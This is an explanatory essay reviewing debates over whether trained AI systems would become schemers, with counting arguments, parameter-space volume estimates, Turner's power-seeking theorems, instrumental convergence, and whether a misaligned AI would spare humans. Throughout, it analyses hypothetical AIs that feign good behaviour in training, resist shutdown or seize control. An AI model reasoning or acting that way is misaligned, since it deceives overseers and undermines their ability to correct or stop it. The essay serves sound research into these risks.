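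Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Many were close to the good networks in parameter space, yet ordinary training didn't produce them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

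These results rule out treating training as a random draw from all the functions that fit the data. Training must have a strong inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. But the results aren't direct evidence against scheming, because a capable schemer would generalize too. A model that secretly wanted paperclips, and was waiting for a chance to act on that goal, would add new pairs of numbers correctly for the same reason it did the old ones.

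Belrose and Pope think their objection also defeats the hazy argument, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit as well. Carlsmith replied with another example about Bob. Suppose Bob's town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, so we expect him to go to a cinema, but we learn that he went golfing last week. Our guess was wrong, but this tells us very little about where he eats. Carlsmith argued that if the success of ordinary training shows that it favours models with some feature, we still need to know what the feature is and whether schemers lack it.

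### Equal probability of what?

Belrose and Pope also attack the principle of indifference itself. It seems to work for dice because manufacturers make dice so that each face comes up equally often. If we spread our credence evenly over all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners. And if we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives everything a 50% chance.

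The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Suppose we choose two random points on the circle and join them. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
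- Suppose we choose a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
- Suppose we choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

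A measure assigns sizes to the parts of a space of possibilities, and each of these methods puts a different measure on the same chords. The phrase "at random" doesn't specify which measure to use. If a machine drew the chords, the question would have a definite answer, and we could find it by studying the machine.

Goals are harder to measure than chords. Someone could count one goal for each noun in a dictionary, the goal of getting more of that thing and nothing else. "Welfare" would then be one goal among tens of thousands. Someone else could divide goals into those that give people some weight and those that give them none, and count each group as 1/2 of the total. A third person could count the parameter settings that would produce each goal in a particular network. The first two counts mostly reflect how English speakers divide up the world. The third has the advantage of counting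 parameters, which are what training changes.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes rescuing the principle by applying it only to the more fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. A defender of the counting argument might then say that an AI's goals explain its behaviour, so we can treat possible goals as equally likely even though we can't do the same for behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that training usually produces a collection of habits that depend on context, rather than a model with a separate slot for its goal. On their view, we may later find it useful to describe those habits as the pursuit of a goal.

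They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then picks the plan that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would lead the system to ones that exploit quirks of the rating program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery.

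This is a good reason not to assume that every trained model has one neat goal that it pursues everywhere. But human brains are untidy too, and we can still explain why someone bought a plane ticket by saying where they wanted to go. If developers train systems to carry out long projects, we will probably be able to explain much of their behavior in the same way.

Rejecting the principle of indifference also leaves us without a rule for cases where it seems roughly right. Carlsmith asked Belrose and Pope about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Nobody designed the town to be fair, the way manufacturers design dice to be, but 1 in 1,000 still seems a sensible credence that a resident we know nothing about is the murderer. Evidence about that resident should change it quickly.

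### How much of the space does a trained network take up?

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure regions of parameter space directly. A network with a million parameters corresponds to a single point in a million-dimensional space. Around the point for a trained network, they considered the neighbourhood of points at which the network would behave almost identically. A point belongs to this neighbourhood if the outputs change by no more than a small amount anywhere along the straight line from the trained network to that point. They measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and usually allowed an average of 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

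The local volume of the trained network is the size of this neighbourhood. Developers begin training by drawing parameters at random from a particular distribution. If we measure size by that distribution, the local volume is the probability that this initial draw lands in the neighbourhood.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate it by picking random directions, finding how far they can go in each before the network's behaviour changes too much, and combining the distances into a volume. The simplest version nearly always gives a figure that is far too low, because random sampling tends to miss the directions that account for most of the volume. These are a few directions in which a network can often change a great deal with hardly any effect. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample them more heavily, using information that common training software already records, and then correct for the uneven sampling.

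For Pythia 31M, a very small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate the probability at about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

or 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. They compare this to correctly guessing a specific atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

Nobody could have found Pythia 31M by drawing parameters at random, but its developers produced it by ordinary training. So training can reliably find a certain kind of network even if such networks take up a tiny share of the parameter space. A second training run from a different random start would probably have ended in a different neighbourhood of that space, perhaps also tiny, with a model that worked about as well. The estimate shows that a target's small size is a poor reason to expect training to miss it. It doesn't show that training will hit every small target, and safe goals might be one that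 it misses.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image-recognition networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one with poisoning. The poisoned network overfitted and ended with the smaller local volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, but this changed after about 30,000 steps, when its results on new images also became much worse. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, that training finds certain kinds of network mainly because they take up more of the parameter space than others that fit the data equally well. On this view, the design of neural networks gives simple functions a lot of that space, and simple functions tend to generalize. An earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022) also gives the hypothesis some support. They drew random parameters repeatedly until a network fit the training data, and on very simple tasks these networks generalized about as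 well as networks trained by gradient descent.

The evidence is still thin. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and they think the strictest version of the volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks. But if some version is right, we can use a kind of counting and compare the volume of safe networks with the volume of unsafe ones that score equally well in training. It wouldn't matter that both volumes are small. Scherlis and Belrose compared good and bad image classifiers, none of which were schemers, but they hope their method might one day help people detect scheming.

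### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worries about scheming, had already made a similar reply to Belrose and Pope. He said their parallel argument counts functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs, when it should count the algorithms that compute them, and that simple functions are computed by more algorithms than complex ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that every program is 1,000 bits long and that the computer ignores any bits left over. A program for addition needs 200 bits. The other 800 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰⁰ programs add correctly. A program that memorizes the training answers needs 700 bits for its table. Even if the other 300 bits can specify any behaviour on new problems, there are only 2³⁰⁰ such programs. The programs that generalize outnumber the ones that memorize by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, even though there are far more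 ways to get addition wrong than right.

Counting programs therefore doesn't imply that networks should overfit, so Belrose and Pope's parallel doesn't refute every counting argument. Counting this way amounts to weighting functions by their simplicity. It is harder to tell whether the weighted count favours schemers. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thinks it does. He imagines a program that contains the words "The goal is" followed by random bits from memory. Nearly all the resulting goals would be something other than helpfulness, and a sufficiently capable model with any of them would still give the right answers in training.

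Another commenter asks what counting contributes once we have weighted the possibilities. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, because every ticket has the same chance and nearly all tickets lose. But if a coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about that chance is wrong. A defender of the counting argument answered that we can still count if we multiply each number by the relative probability of the things counted. The argument then depends on those probabilities. Hubinger said that he would be happy to count over the parameters of real networks, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

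Some defenders of the counting argument reply that we needn't settle on a measure, because almost any natural one gives friendly goals a small share unless we build something about human values into it. They are probably right about goals drawn at random. But working cars are also a small share of the possible arrangements of metal under any natural measure, and that has no bearing on what a car factory produces. The reply would be much more worrying if it held for the goals that training on human writing and human feedback tends to produce, but that would be a claim about training, and it would need evidence about training.

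*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* criticizes a statement by the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Diagnostic dilution is the mistake of replacing what we know with something weaker. If Bob is a doctor, he can prescribe medications, so he can probably prescribe the drug Ozempic. If Bob is a vet, he can prescribe medications too, but we can conclude that he can prescribe Ozempic only by ignoring what his job is. Similarly, something true of most possible powerful AIs may be false of one whose developers trained it on human writing to be a helpful assistant. Considering everything we know won't always be reassuring, though, since we might also know that the developers sometimes rewarded the AI for deceiving them.

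A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues against Yudkowsky and Soares using a small piece of evidence about training from Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a system on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than get the coin. But when the coin's position varied in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the system learned to get the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fit those episodes. This is only partly reassuring, because the system did learn the wrong goal at first. The researchers also knew which feature of the game to vary and could see when the system was running past the coin, which developers of more powerful systems may not be able to do.

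### One safe goal in a billion

Suppose that exactly one of a billion possible goals is safe, and that every goal is equally likely before training. Training then establishes a series of facts about how the model behaves, each of which fits the safe goal and rules out half of the remaining unsafe ones. Since 2³⁰ is about a billion, thirty such facts would cut a billion unsafe goals down to about one.

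In the last column of the table, the one change is that 1,000 of the unsafe goals are assumed to lead to exactly the same behaviour in training as the safe goal, so no fact about that behaviour can rule them out.

| Facts established | Unsafe goals left | Probability that the goal is safe | The same, with 1,000 lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | about 977,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
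| 20 | about 954 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 30 | about 1 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 40 | about 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If every rival goal would produce different behavior from the safe goal somewhere in training, the safe goal's low starting odds hardly matter, because ten more facts take it from about even odds to near certainty. But if some rivals would produce identical behavior throughout training, the safe goal's probability stops rising, and adding more facts beyond thirty doesn't increase it.

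Only inductive bias can change the odds between goals that behave alike in training. Suppose that the training method is *b* times as likely to land on the safe goal as on any particular lookalike, and that there are *R* lookalikes. Once training has removed all the other rivals,

odds that the goal is safe = *b* : *R*.

When *R* is 1,000, a *b* of 1 gives the 0.1% in the table, a *b* of 10,000 gives odds of 10 to 1 (about 91%), and a *b* of 1/10 gives odds of 1 to 10,000 (about 0.01%). More training of the same kind doesn't change *R* or *b*. Developers can reduce *R* by making training more varied, as happened with the coin, and they may be able to raise *b* by changing the training method.

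Belrose and Pope think goals that lead to the same behavior are less of a problem than this suggests. They discuss a frog from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument against the theory of natural selection. The frog snaps at flies, and where it lives, small black dots are nearly always flies. Fodor saw no way for evolution to select frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that there doesn't need to be. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, just as training only has to produce AIs that do so.

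That answer is fair as long as the situations stay the same. If somebody starts dropping black pellets in front of a frog that snaps at any dot, the frog will go hungry. For an AI, a real chance to take power could be a similar change. Developers can imitate such a chance during training, but a capable schemer would try to tell the imitation from the real thing and might succeed.

### Does training favour schemers?

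So a lot depends on *b*, which nobody has measured for goals like these. People have given theoretical arguments both that training favours schemers and that it favours non-schemers.

The main reason to expect schemers is that training seems to favour simple solutions, and a schemer's goal can be very simple because it can be almost anything. A model that isn't scheming needs a goal close to what its developers reward, which might be complicated. Carlsmith agrees that this gives schemers some advantage but thinks it is probably tiny. Any advanced model, scheming or not, will need concepts such as honesty and reward, so a simpler goal saves only some of the parameters used to point to one concept as the goal instead of another. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one parameter per bit, the simpler goal saves about 50 parameters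 at most, out of perhaps a trillion.

Schemers also need extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour now will serve their goal later, and to keep checking whether the time has come to stop behaving well. Carlsmith imagines a model that can carry out up to 10,000 steps one after another for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the model's thinking. Even on a more generous estimate, a simpler goal frees only 0.0001% of the model's parameters. Parameters and thinking time are different resources, and he calls this a toy calculation, but he guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it. Developers might be able to increase this disadvantage by giving models less time, or by making them write out their reasoning where people can read it.

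A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that the complexity of planning and deception may not count as evidence against scheming. Both take a complicated mind, so a random network is unlikely to be capable of them. But anyone asking about the goals of a very powerful AI has already assumed that it can do both. The commenter accepts that deception also takes extra time, and that this is some evidence against scheming, though perhaps very little.

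Belrose and Pope offer two further reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically at some subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. These are the right sort of reasons, because they are about how training works, but Belrose and Pope give them only a few lines. The point about shallow networks has also weakened since then. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can take many steps even if each pass through the network allows only a few.

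At the end of their essay, Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their case against the strict counting argument is convincing, but it doesn't support a figure that low. If one argument for scheming fails, we should return to the probability we would give without it, and there are other arguments for scheming. Carlsmith describes two that are based on how training proceeds and don't rely on counting finished models.

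Two stories describe how training could produce a schemer. In the first, a model picks up a long-term goal early on because the goal happens to go along with high scores. Later it comes to understand that it is in training and plays along for the sake of that goal. In the second, the model's goal is slightly wrong when it comes to understand its situation, and turning it into a schemer is the easiest change that raises its score. The number of schemer-like goals matters somewhat in the second story, because the more of them there are, the closer one is likely to be to the model's current goal. But early training will probably have pushed the model towards what its developers reward, so a goal they would be happy with may be closer still.

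## If power helps with most goals, will AI probably seek it?

Even if nobody can tell which goal training will give an AI, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour. A system that wants paperclips and a system that wants staples would both find steel, electricity and money useful, and neither could make anything if it were switched off. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He suggests staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Many later writers treat most of these as forms of power.

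Even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek resources. Suppose a system wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but Bostrom points out that the system would keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as it gave up nothing by doing so and had nothing better to do. Often it would have to give something up. He thinks that agents without an easy way to get and use resources may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways people don't fully understand.

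### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would be useful to what agents will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a stronger one. Applied to power, they are:

- **Goal Realization:** power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
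- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

Each claim could be true while the next is false. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep getting his salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power needn't destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. Carlsmith's six-premise argument for existential risk from AI depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which evidence that power is useful doesn't establish by itself.

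People often defend that claim by saying that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that misaligned systems will want to take over. Thorstad replies that a system could be misaligned because it slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea. A system willing to disempower humanity would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people would lose.

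Training can produce slightly wrong goals, as happened in the video game with the coin. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. Thorstad thinks that none of these examples comes close to the necessary degree of misalignment, and that many involve very simple systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

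He is right that small errors in a system's goals don't imply disastrous ones. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a system can know the right answer about tumours without caring about it. Dung made the same point about machines that write good ethics papers. We also can't learn much from the conversation about what a model would do if it could carry out the research.

### A vote among reward functions

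Some researchers have tried to replace the informal arguments with theorems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known result. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. When the rate is 1, only the long-run average reward matters. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed and ask how the optimal policy changes as the reward function changes.

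Suppose the factory system can either let its managers shut it down for good or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle into making paperclips, staples or pins forever. That makes four possible end states, three of which require it to keep running. If only the long-run average reward matters, the optimal policy takes whichever action leads to the end state with the highest reward.

We can assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four end states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Turner and colleagues call such a set of permuted reward functions an orbit. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the assignments and another end state gets it in the other 18, so carrying on is better in 18 of the 24. When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that within each orbit, more functions favour it than favour the alternative, whichever rewards we start with.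 We get the same proportion if we draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, because each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best a quarter of the time.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with the one for paperclips, and then carrying on is best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour carrying on as favour shutdown. We can also swap shutdown's reward with the one for staples or pins, and we never get the same assignment twice, so at least three assignments favour carrying on for every one that favours shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved the "at least as many" version for any world in which one action's possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's, given some technical conditions. *Parametrically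 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves the version with a ratio.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the reward an optimal agent could get from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and only the long run matters, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. The state where the system can still choose among three products has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

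In this example, the action that gives more power is also usually optimal, but that isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe another world in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

### From permuted rewards to trained systems

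Counting the 24 reward functions in the example equally is a choice of measure, like counting possible goals equally. The factory's developers aren't equally likely to build a system with each one. If the developers manage to give shutdown the highest reward whenever the managers ask for it, the other assignments make no difference. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

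Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer robbery, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out that way. He adds blackmail, at −150, and murder, at −500. Now 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions would make him a criminal, just as 18 of the 24 assignments in the factory favoured carrying on. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

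This is a strong objection to using the vote as a forecast. Thorstad goes further and suggests that training far from perfect would be enough for a superintelligent system to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what training does, and the objection to counting doesn't support it.

He also asks what would happen if developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, in which the system might count sheep, that it can move between but never leave. If the factory system could choose between 297 Dreamland states and three products, the best state would be in Dreamland 99% of the time, by the same reasoning that implied shutdown would rarely be best. If we accept this result, developers have an easy way to make systems harmless. We could object that a clever system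 would see all 297 states as much the same, but then we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

Defenders can fairly say that a system with goals about the outside world would care about the difference between paperclips and staples and not about which sheep it was counting, so the outside world really does offer it more. But then the argument depends on which goals AI systems will have, and it was supposed to work without our knowing that.

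Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over. If the factory system keeps making staples, it has kept its options open without disempowering anyone, and an agent could seek power in the formal sense in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

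Another gap is that trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli partly close it by showing that the swapping argument depends only on a property they call retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to the other. A system that always shuts down, whatever the rewards, isn't retargetable.

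Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older training method called DQN explores so badly that none of the reward settings they consider produces a player that leaves the first room. A better method, Go-Explore, can find its way around the level, so changing the rewards can change where the player ends up. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore produce power-seeking systems for most reward functions. The first claim seems likely, since people want methods that can train a system to do many different jobs. But developers who can train a system to pursue almost any outcome can also train it to pursue a safe one, so we still need to know how reliably they can get the outcome they intend.

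Turner has also argued that a trained system's goal needn't be the reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to allow for this by considering the set of goals compatible with a system's training. They argue that a system that learns one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach is closer to real training, but the probability still depends on how likely training is to produce each goal in the set. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question.

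### What agents with random goals would do

Suppose an agent's goals were picked at random instead of being shaped by training. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that instrumental rationality would still make some choices more likely than others. The agent would tend to leave less to chance and to keep its existing desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but that he doubts this would lead an agent to disempower people. Getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

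Bostrom also lists the tendency to keep existing desires, but philosophers disagree about it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, one standard reason to expect an AI to resist correction is weaker than it looks.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the idea that power is a convergent goal. He considers agents that maximise expected value and have randomly generated values, with no outcome favoured in advance. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each.

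If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent can do a little better whatever it wants, so it is virtually certain to choose that position. Survival usually counts as more power than destruction, since an agent that survives can typically do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

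Gallow has warned that under some definitions, power is trivially useful. Tarsney admits that his proofs are fairly elementary, but he points out that they also imply that an agent offered more options in every direction would accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to get them.

Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict what a random agent will probably do in every such case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Consider two agents:

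- One is easy to please and values three of the outcomes at 1 and the last at 0. By ruling out the bad outcome it gets an expected value of 1. The other position would give it only 5/6.
- The other is hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Ruling out an outcome gives it an expected value of 1/3, while raising the probability of its favourite gives it 1/2.

Neither position is simply the more powerful one. To predict which one an agent will choose, we have to know something about its values.

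Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser of expected value could do better than having absolute power, whatever its values, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous.

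### When power-seeking becomes probable

Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent would be to seek power when the attempt might fail and leave it worse off. We can work out a simple case. Suppose the factory system can resist shutdown, with probability *p* of success. If it succeeds, it can choose among *n* end states, and if it fails, it gets a reward of 0, the worst possible. If it lets its managers shut it down, it gets the reward for shutdown. We draw the rewards for shutdown and for the *n* end states independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

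The system does better by resisting if *p* times the highest of the *n* rewards is greater than the reward for shutdown. The highest of *n* draws has an expected value of *n*/(*n* + 1), so

probability that resisting is better = *p* × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Chance that resistance succeeds | 3 end states open | 99 end states open |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 9.9% |

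The top row on the left shows the original example, in which shutdown was best a quarter of the time. When resistance will probably fail, resisting is usually a mistake, and adding 96 more end states hardly changes that.

These figures depend heavily on how we draw the rewards. Suppose one randomly chosen end state is worth 1 and the rest, including failure, are worth 0. With three end states open besides shutdown, the system does better by resisting in 75% of draws, even if its chance of success is only 1%, because it has nothing to lose unless shutdown is the state worth 1. If instead only failure and one randomly chosen end state are worth 0, and the rest are worth 1, it does better by resisting in just 25% of draws. Developers who can't choose a system's goals precisely might still make it safer by ensuring that it does fairly well when it cooperates.

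The rewards in this example also leave out any dislike of taking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so the two possibilities may cancel out. But we do know something about the systems developers train, and many developers will try to make them averse to power, though whether they succeed again depends on training.

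One agent can also have power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can get what it wants only if the others can't stop it.

Together, these arguments make dangerous power-seeking probable for a fairly specific kind of system. Such a system plans well and wants some lasting change in the world that it could achieve much better with more control. It gives little weight to what people would lose, and cooperating would get it little of what it wants. It also has a good chance of gaining control without losing much in the process. A system with all these features would be dangerous whether it wanted to make paperclips or staples. An equally intelligent system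 running a factory would have little reason to take it over if it wanted to finish this week's orders and to stop when its managers asked.

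## Would a very small concern for humans be enough to spare them?

An AI might give a small but nonzero weight to what people would lose. Suppose a misaligned AI has taken control of the world and cares about people just enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on them. If it later used the energy of thousands of stars, that trillionth might keep everyone alive and comfortable. The trillionth is a weight within the AI's values, not a probability.

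A powerful AI with no concern for people at all would probably kill them. Soares has pointed out that it could burn plants and animals for fuel, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave Earth to freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Christiano disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky mostly about whether AIs would be completely indifferent to people.

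### Why an AI might care a little

*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023) argues that wanting aliens to enjoy whatever they enjoy is itself a human value, and that an AI will share it only if somebody works out how to instill it. Christiano replied in the comments that AIs could easily end up with a tiny amount of what he called kindness, a willingness to use resources to help whatever weak agents exist get what they want.

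His main evidence is how people behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks we would spend well over a millionth on the preferences of weak creatures such as cows. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. He was surprised that they were so sure AIs would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only comparable minds anyone has observed.

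Christiano also thinks that training would do almost nothing to remove such a small concern, since the concern would hardly ever affect the AI's score. The messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has 300 separate preferences, each with a 1% chance of being a concern for people. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If one process makes either all of them kind or none, the chance stays at 1%. Messiness therefore makes a kind preference more likely only if the preferences arise somewhat independently.

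Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for example, and they used empathy to predict each other. Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against Yudkowsky. If ten different things each made people a little kinder, something will probably make other minds a little kinder too. Today's AIs, for example, learn by imitating human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano could accept a probability of 50% or somewhat lower that an AI would be slightly kind, but not one near zero.

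People tend to think their own quirks are common, so one might suspect Christiano of singling out kindness because humans happen to have it. He answers that any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind, so we aren't asking only because we are kind ourselves. Still, humans are only one example, which is thin evidence. He found it a compelling counterargument that evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. If kindness often reduced an AI's reward, enough training would eventually remove it.

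The way people treat animals is also a mixed precedent. One commenter on Soares's post would spend a large part of his money on ending factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Humanity spends much more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a small kindness can exist alongside a much larger preference that harms the same creatures. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty. Christiano agreed that an AI might well have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want. He objected only to the claim that it would kill them out of indifference.

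### Caring in the wrong way

Soares grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that the AI would care in that way. For example, it might grant every wish within some budget, so that only people who wished very carefully would survive. He also asks whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

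He doesn't think people are kind in Christiano's sense either. He might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship. A similar concern, for fish as he would like them to be, would outweigh his small concern for fish as they are. A concern for something slightly different could outweigh an AI's concern for people in the same way.

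Christiano replied that when ordinary people find that a creature hates their help, they try something else. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive and wondering whether we would murder them all. If we had no reason to kill them and cared about them slightly, we could leave them alone with a trillionth of the universe, without needing to work out what they would want if they were much wiser. Soares remained sceptical, but the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

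Oliver Habryka, another commenter, expects a concern for whoever happens to be alive would disappear once an AI had thought its values through. The AI might prefer an idealized version of humanity to the people who actually exist. Habryka thinks he would probably give up the same concern himself. Christiano doesn't believe people would abandon 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect. Both rely mostly on their sense of how reflection would change people, and it might change an AI differently.

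### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some people argue that superintelligent systems will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers by calculating what leaving it alone would cost. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of π*R*². By the time the light has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, about 150 billion metres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share of it is therefore

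π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose this fraction of its income by leaving a gap for Earth.

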